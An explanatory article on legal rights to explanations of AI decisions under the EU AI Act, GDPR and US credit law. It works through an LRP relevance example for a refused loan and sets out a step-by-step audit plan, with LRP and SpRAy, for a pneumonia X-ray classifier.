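Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. AI systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

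Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the GDPR right's precedence may limit Article 86's practical effect. After the 2025 ruling, Article 86 probably matters most where a loan officer makes a real decision and the score is only one of several factors.

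### Did the right to an explanation move to 2027?

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to prepare technical documentation. These sections will apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

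The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86 or the general application date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the article under Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes instead that in practice the right follows the high-risk timetable and begins on 2 December 2027.

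Two arguments for the later date come from the text of the Omnibus. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2), which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. Second, the Omnibus amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. If "operators" includes deployers, as the Act's definition provides, a bank that starts using a credit model in 2026 may not have to give explanations under Article 86 until it makes such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

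These arguments make the later date more plausible in practice, although the literal wording supports the earlier one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, the Omnibus also affects Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people that they are using such a system. That article is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so until December 2027 an applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about. Anyone refused a loan today has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision counts as automated.

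### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit or take other adverse action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons, as quoted in the WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*.

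In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that this duty also applies when a complex algorithm prevents the lender from accurately identifying its reasons. A lender using a neural network therefore could not excuse a vague notice by saying that nobody understands the network. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

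The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault suggests that the bureau withdrew the circular under a general policy of reissuing guidance, even if lawful, only where doing so would reduce compliance burdens. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they can no longer rely on the circular to show how the bureau applies the rule to complex models.

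### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a small neural network to score loan applications for risk. Let $i$ be monthly income and $d$ existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and let $m$ be the number of missed payments. The network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 2i), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(m), \qquad f = 2h_1 + 2h_2$$

The first neuron measures how far the debt exceeds two months' income. The bank refuses any application with a score above 7. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, owes €6,000 and has missed three payments, so $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$. The score is 4 + 6 = 10, so the bank refuses the loan.

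The table gives the relevance scores for this decision under three propagation rules. Positive scores support the refusal. The last column shows how much each factor would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the bank to approve the loan.

| Factor | Applicant | LRP-0 | Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | Positive-only | Needed for approval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | −8 | −2 | 0 | €2,750 |
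| Debt | €6,000 | 12 | 6 | 4 | €4,500 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Each set of scores sums to 10, but the main reason for the refusal is debt under LRP-0 and missed payments under the positive-only rule. With the gamma rule, debt comes first if $\gamma$ is below 1 and missed payments come first if it is above 1.

Income does not appear as a reason for refusal under any of the three rules. LRP-0 even gives it a score of −8, because any income lowers the risk score compared with no income. But the applicant would have received the loan if they had earned another €750 a month, so it would be misleading to say that income was not a problem.

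Comparing the applicant with other applicants changes the ranking again. Suppose a typical successful applicant earns €2,500, owes €5,500 and has missed no payments, which gives a score of 1. Of the nine-point difference, missed payments account for 6 points, lower income for 2 and higher debt for 1. Debt is now the smallest factor, and income counts as a reason for refusal. An applicant who asks "Why me and not them?" probably wants this kind of comparison, which standard relevance scores do not provide.

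### What would have changed the decision?

The last column of the table contains counterfactuals. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €2,750. This fits the CJEU's suggestion closely and gives her something to act on.

She could try to work this out from the relevance scores. LRP-0 gives income a relevance of −8 for a value of 2, which implies that each extra €1,000 lowers the score by 4. She needs to lose three points, so an extra €750 is enough. This works only because the first neuron stays active over that range. If the bank refused scores above 5 instead of 7, the same calculation would suggest an income of €3,250, but the neuron switches off at €3,000, and above that the score stays at 6 however much she earns. The bank would have to run the network with different incomes to find this out.

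Rerunning the network also helps if she wants to contest the data. Suppose one of the missed payments was somebody else's. Correcting the record would lower her score from 10 to 8, which is still too high. If two were somebody else's, the score would be 6 and the bank would have to approve the loan. The relevance scores show that missed payments matter, but she needs the new result and the threshold to know whether a correction would help.

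Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* points out that they depend heavily on how the analyst measures distance and on which features can change independently. In the example, the smallest change in euros is the €750 rise in income, but the €1,500 cut in debt is smaller as a percentage (25% compared with 37.5%). The applicant also cannot undo payments she has already missed, and her income and debt may change together, for example if she borrows to train for a better-paid job.

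A counterfactual also leaves out most of the reasoning. The applicant learns that €750 more would have been enough, but not that her missed payments accounted for more than half of the score. A bank could reasonably use attributions to choose which factors to mention and counterfactuals to show how much those factors would have had to change.

### How far LRP meets each duty

For a GDPR explanation, LRP can help the bank identify which of the applicant's data affected her score most. The bank still has to put the result into plain words and check that LRP's relevance scores match what the network does. A good explanation would probably mention her missed payments and her debt relative to her income, then say what would have led to approval.

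Article 86 requires more information about how the bank reached its decision than LRP can provide. If a loan officer read the application, called the employer and then refused the loan, LRP can explain only the risk score. The bank must say how much weight the officer gave to the score and whether the phone call was one of the main elements of the decision.

LRP may be more useful for the duties between provider and deployer. A provider could include it in the system so that the loan officer sees which factors raised each score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents to accompany explanation algorithms and suggests these documents could help providers meet Article 13. For LRP, such a card would need to state the composite and warn the officer that negative relevance for income does not mean income is high enough.

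An explanation tool does not by itself provide the human oversight that Article 14 requires. In the study with black borders, people shown LRP heatmaps did only slightly better than guessing. Loan officers would see a short list of named factors, which is easier to read than a heatmap, but they might still accept a wrong score because the reasons look plausible.

For the technical documentation under Annex IV, results for many applications are more useful than an explanation of one. The provider could report which factors usually have high relevance and whether SpRAy found an unexpected group of refusals. The Annex does not require LRP, and the provider could document the system's logic in other ways.

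LRP can rank possible principal reasons for a US notice. But the ranking changes with the propagation rule, so a bank could attribute the same refusal to debt or to missed payments. The bank would have to justify its choice of rule if the applicant challenged the notice. LRP also works only on neural networks and other models with suitable propagation rules, and most of the evidence on its faithfulness comes from images and text, not from credit data.

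None of these uses shows that the bank is entitled to decide as it does. If a network refuses people because of their postcode, LRP may correctly give the postcode high relevance, but it cannot show whether using postcodes is fair or lawful. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that methods that generate explanations are inadequate for credit scoring, and argues for "justifiable AI" and a broad interpretation of the word "explanation". In the example, the bank would have to justify counting missed payments and refusing people with scores above 7.

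### When the bank chooses the explanation

The bank and the applicant have opposing interests. She wants to find a mistake or weak reason to challenge, and the bank may prefer an explanation that gives her nothing to challenge. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argue that post-hoc explanations, which an algorithm computes after the model has made its decision, should not be used in such cases.

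They argue that no single explanation is the true one, even if everyone has the same model and data. The party providing the explanation can therefore choose among many defensible ones without falsifying anything or designing the model to deceive a particular explanation method.

This could easily happen in the loan example. If the bank uses LRP-0, the main reason is the applicant's debt, and she might object that the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid. If it uses the positive-only rule, the main reason is three missed payments, which she can hardly dispute if the record is correct. Both rules are standard, and the bank could compute both sets of scores before deciding which to send her.

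Some authors are more optimistic about explanation methods in general. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, describes them as practically indispensable for accountability and transparency, and says they help uncover bias. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* sees a role for documented explanations under both Article 13 and Article 86. Documentation would at least show which propagation rule the bank had used. If the bank had to choose the rule before receiving any applications, it could not pick the most convenient one for each refusal, but it could still choose one that generally produced hard-to-contest reasons.

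Much of this disagreement concerns who uses the explanation. Bordt and colleagues' objection is strongest when the applicant receives one set of scores from the bank and cannot check them. It is weaker when the bank's own developers look for faults, because they have less reason to mislead themselves. An independent auditor with access to the model can compute the scores under several rules and treat a conclusion that holds under all of them as better supported. In the example, missed payments have a relevance of 6 under every rule, while the score for debt ranges from 4 to 12.

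Counterfactuals do not remove the conflict of interest, because the bank can choose among several true ones. It might mention only the missed payments, which the applicant cannot change, and leave out the €750 in income. But a court-appointed expert can test each counterfactual, for example by entering an income of €2,750 and checking whether the network approves the loan. The claim that debt contributed 12 points has no equally direct test, since recomputing the score under the same rule shows only that the bank did the arithmetic correctly. If a bank relies on relevance scores in a dispute, the court should ask for the rule, the reason for choosing it and the results of changing the factors that the bank names.

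## How would an audit with LRP and SpRAy be carried out?

An auditor using LRP and SpRAy examines heatmaps to find features that a network may be relying on, then alters those features and measures how the output changes. Computing the heatmaps requires access to the network's internals, but an auditor without the weights can still carry out the second step by submitting altered inputs and reading the outputs.

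### What the auditor needs from the developer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations, and white-box access covers all the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and uses the system, including source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

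An audit with LRP and SpRAy needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. LRP uses the network's weights and architecture. The auditor also needs the preprocessing code, because a harmless-looking step such as padding can introduce an artefact. SpRAy needs images representative of those the model will be given in use, and the training images can help the auditor trace an artefact to its source.

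All of this must belong to the version in use, since an update can add or remove a fault. To check this, the auditor can compare cryptographic hashes of the supplied and deployed weight files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) recommend cryptographic methods for protecting models and data in the supply chain in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. The auditor can also run a hundred images through both the supplied copy and the deployed product. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the weights or the preprocessing must differ.

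A developer may not want to give an auditor the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the auditor writes the analysis using a mock model and mock data, then submits it to be run on the real model and data.

This is enough for LRP, but the developer has to restrict what the server returns. Casper and colleagues warn that someone could reconstruct a model from the products of its weights and activations, which LRP computes in every layer as the contributions $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. An auditor who saw an activation of 0.8 and a contribution of 1.6 could divide 1.6 by 0.8 to recover the weight, 2. The server should therefore return the relevance scores and withhold the individual contributions.

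The auditor could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, and Casper and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI.

### Working without the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. Nobody can test every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Explanations based only on queries also often fail to identify the features that cause an output. However, much of the paper's evidence concerns inputs designed to make a system fail, not heatmaps, and access to the weights does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

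*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also points out that queries have the advantage of showing how the system would behave in practice. This holds as long as the auditor queries the same system that users do.

For closed models, Innani and colleagues recommend methods that alter the input, such as LIME and RISE. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered versions of an image, and RISE covers random parts of the image and compares the resulting scores. A simpler method, occlusion, covers one region at a time. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so each occlusion map takes 197 queries, one for each covered square and one for the unaltered image. Mapping 2,000 images takes 394,000 queries.

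An auditor could cluster these maps much like LRP heatmaps, although the published results for SpRAy come from LRP and its variants. Clustering relevance at a deeper layer requires access to the model's internals.

Berghoff and colleagues suggest that a substitute model might sometimes help if the auditor can't get white-box access. The auditor would train a similar network and run LRP on it. The heatmaps would explain only the substitute, but the auditor could use them to choose features to test on the real model.

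### Planning the audit of an X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital asks an auditor to examine a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Berghoff and colleagues mention a classifier that relied on the word "portable" on some scans. Portable machines are useful for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word may correlate with disease.

The discoveries that Berghoff and colleagues credit to LRP came from research, not commissioned audits. The procedure described here combines methods from such research with published recommendations and is not an established audit standard.

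The auditor first writes down what the audit is meant to establish. Berghoff and colleagues describe the Claims, Arguments, Evidence framework for systems that existing standards do not fully cover. The claim might be that the network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and does not rely on text added to the scan. The argument is the reasoning for why certain tests would support this claim, and the evidence is the test results. In an extended version, the assessor also uses counterclaims to keep asking why the system might be unsafe, which helps counteract confirmation bias.

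The auditor then chooses the settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. The first three items specify the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. The table shows how an auditor could apply the checklist to the X-ray classifier, with occlusion as a second method.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the X-ray audit |
|---|---|---|
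| R1 | Model, training context and output explained | Version and hash; training data; pneumonia score minus no-pneumonia score, before the softmax |
| R2 | Definition of a feature and method of display | Single pixels; signed scores; one colour scale for all heatmaps |
| R3 | Baseline or reference | Lowest and highest pixel values for the box rule |
| R4 | Meaning of an absent feature | For occlusion, a blurred square |
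| R5 | Path or sampling design | For occlusion, the size and spacing of the squares |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Conservation, and the share of relevance that biases or $\varepsilon$ absorb |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Random seeds for the clustering |
| R8 | Sanity check | Change in the heatmaps after randomising the weights |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Deletion curve; change in the heatmaps after adding slight noise |
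| R10 | Known failure modes | Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class; correlated features |

The checklist has no item specifically for LRP's conservation rule, although Sarpong and Commey name it as one of five choices that define an attribution. Their two worked examples use SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An auditor using LRP should therefore add the composite, its parameters and the treatment of biases. Innani and colleagues do ask researchers to report LRP's propagation rules. The checklist also covers only explanations of single predictions, so the auditor has to add SpRAy's settings, such as the heatmap size, distance measure, number of neighbours and layers. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not as a community-approved standard.

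The auditor should sign and date the plan before computing any heatmaps, so that nobody can pick the composite with the most convenient result. The plan can name a second composite to use if the first fails its tests.

The plan should also set a limit on how much an irrelevant feature can affect the model's output. For example, it might require that changing text on the scan alters no more than 2% of diagnoses. The auditor needs the hospital's clinicians to help choose this figure, because it depends on the harm a wrong diagnosis would cause.

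### From heatmaps to a suspected feature

The auditor computes the heatmaps with independent software, using the weights that passed the version check. A developer can make explanations misleading without changing the model's predictions, so an auditor should not rely on heatmaps that the developer supplies.

Before interpreting the heatmaps, the auditor tests the composite by comparing the heatmaps for the two diagnoses and by deleting image regions in order of relevance. A poor result in either test is evidence against the composite but does not measure the quality of the classifier. Innani and colleagues list ROAR, which retrains the network on the altered images, as an alternative to deletion, but the retrained network is not the one the hospital will use.

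Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describing where they disagree. In the X-ray audit, LRP can serve as the gradient-based method and occlusion as the perturbation-based one. If both highlight the word "portable", the auditor has a stronger reason to investigate it. If LRP highlights a rib but covering the rib hardly changes the score, the LRP heatmap may be wrong, or the network may be using the same information from elsewhere in the scan.

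The auditor next runs SpRAy separately on the scans with and without pneumonia. Doing this at the input, a middle layer and a late layer gives six sets of clusters. The auditor should keep all of them, including those that look normal, so that someone else can check the selection.

Counting the scans from each hospital in each cluster also helps. A cluster almost entirely from one hospital may reflect that hospital's equipment. Innani and colleagues list consistency across hospitals, scanners and staining methods as a requirement for verifying a model, and report that current studies rarely test it.

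Two radiologists then look at scans and heatmaps from each cluster, together with randomly chosen scans from the rest of the class. Each writes down what the cluster's scans have in common and whether it is relevant to pneumonia. They should work separately and without knowing what the auditor suspects. They should also be allowed to answer that they cannot tell, because otherwise they may invent a pattern. If a highlighted region contains several possible features, concept-level tools may help separate them.

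Suppose both radiologists describe one cluster as scans with the word "portable" in the upper corner. The auditor now has a specific feature to test, but has not yet shown that the model is at fault.

### Changing the feature and measuring the effect

Innani and colleagues caution that attribution methods such as LRP do not by themselves establish that a region influences the output. To test this, the auditor has to alter the region realistically. For tissue images, they recommend blurring the region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or slightly varying its colour. They advise against black or single-colour patches, which look unlike real tissue and can mislead the network. On an X-ray, the auditor can replace the word with the texture of the surrounding background.

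The auditor collects 150 new scans for each combination of diagnosis and label, then removes the word "portable" from the scans that have it and adds it to those that don't. As a control, the auditor makes a separate edit of the same size to an empty part of each scan's background. The table gives invented results for this test.

| Group of 150 scans | Correct without edits | Correct after removing or adding the word | Correct after control edit |
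|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia, with the word | 143 | 114 | 142 |
| Pneumonia, without the word | 112 | 141 | 112 |
| No pneumonia, with the word | 104 | 140 | 105 |
| No pneumonia, without the word | 142 | 106 | 141 |

The edit changed at least 130 of the 600 diagnoses, or about 22%, far above the plan's 2% limit. The control edit changed each of the four totals by at most one scan, so editing alone had little effect.

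The auditor can also check whether the word explains the difference in detections between portable and other scans. The network detected pneumonia in 143 of the scans with the word. When the auditor removed the word, the number fell to 114, close to the 112 for scans that never had it. The word therefore accounts for almost all of the difference. If the number had stayed at 143, the network would probably have been using something else about these scans, such as the patient's position or the image quality.

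Overall accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because it changes little when the word is removed. The network gets 494 of the 600 scans right (82.3%) if all of them carry the word and 508 (84.7%) if none do. But the word changes the kind of mistake the network makes. With the word on every scan, the network misses 16 of the 300 cases of pneumonia and gives 90 false alarms. Without it, the network misses 74 cases and gives 18 false alarms. The auditor should therefore report accuracy with and without the feature separately for each class.

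Some features are harder to edit. If a cluster seems to reflect the scanner's noise, the auditor can compare scans from different machines, but the patients may also differ. Scanning the same people on each machine would give better evidence, though it may be impractical or expose them to unnecessary radiation.

### Records and adverse findings

Each step should leave a record that another auditor can check.

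| Step | Record | Finding that counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the version | Hashes; scores from the supplied and deployed versions | None, but an unexplained difference stops the audit |
| Fix the plan | Signed and dated plan, with limits | None |
| Compute heatmaps | Code, settings, raw relevance scores and tests of the composite | None on its own |
| Run SpRAy | Settings, eigenvalues and a list of the scans in every cluster | None on its own |
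| Ask experts | Each expert's separate written judgement | None on its own, but an irrelevant feature needs testing |
| Change the feature | Original and edited scans, with their scores | A change above the agreed limit and clearly larger than in the control |
| Measure accuracy | Number of correct and incorrect results in every group | Low accuracy in any group, even if the average is good |

The auditor should keep the raw relevance scores as well as the coloured heatmaps, because the colour scale can hide relevant areas. Recording later changes to the plan is also useful, because readers need to know which results came from the original plan. An auditor may have good reasons to add a layer or try another composite after seeing the first results.

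If the experts can't tell what a cluster represents, the auditor should report it as unexplained. Even if SpRAy finds no suspicious clusters, the network may still rely on an artefact, because SpRAy can miss features that a network uses heavily. So the auditor should also test any artefacts that the hospital already suspects, whether or not they appear in a cluster.

If the developer repairs the network, the auditor repeats the version check and measures the effect of the word again, using scans that the developer has not seen. Running SpRAy again can show whether the repaired network now relies on something else.

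### Standards and official guidance

Official guidance covers the management and documentation of AI more fully than tests of a particular network. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues proposed a matrix for scoring how well auditors can examine aspects of AI at each stage, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The paper came from a workshop of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the technical inspection association TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI. Traceability and risk management scored highest because auditors could largely adapt existing methods. Interpretability was among the aspects that needed the most work, along with security, safety and robustness. The scores were rough estimates based on the researchers' experience and are now four years old.

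More detailed guidance exists for assessors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) provides a catalogue to help developers build trustworthy applications and auditors examine them. The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* includes criteria for explainability and bias and covers development, testing, validation and operation. According to the consultancy usd, the BSI has also published a draft audit framework, A5, based on the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. Its first module applies to any technology or use, so an auditor of an X-ray classifier would probably still have to choose the technical tests.

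In September 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes approaches and methods developers, regulators and others can use to meet their explainability objectives. An auditor could cite it to justify including an explanation method in the audit plan, but would still need evidence that the chosen composite works on the network being audited.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that companies may use the harmonised standards to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, was ready in December 2025. A separate series deals with trustworthiness:

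- Part 1 covers logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to the member organisations for comment in May 2026. Good logs could help an auditor find out which version of a network produced a disputed diagnosis.
- Part 2 covers transparency and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* is not specific to any sector, so medical auditors would need more detailed criteria.
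- Part 3 covers human oversight. The public comment period for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, ran until 7 October 2026.

DIN (2026) has also published a European draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. Such a certificate concerns how a company manages its AI, so it would not show whether one of its networks relies on the word "portable".

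Innani and colleagues report that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE marking system specifies how much evidence about explanations a developer must provide. They propose requirements that rise with the risk. Heatmaps might be enough for software that only sorts slides before a pathologist examines them. Moderate-risk applications should need numerical attributions and a test of faithfulness, and high-risk ones should need several methods and tests at more than one hospital.

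Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered explainability recommended but not essential for AI tools that predict disease or treatment response. It considered reliable reference diagnoses, good performance and success on new patient groups essential. On this view, a tool that performs well in clinical trials may not need an explanation for every prediction. But a trial can miss a spurious correlation if the data from all the participating hospitals contain the same artefact, and an audit with LRP and SpRAy could help find it.
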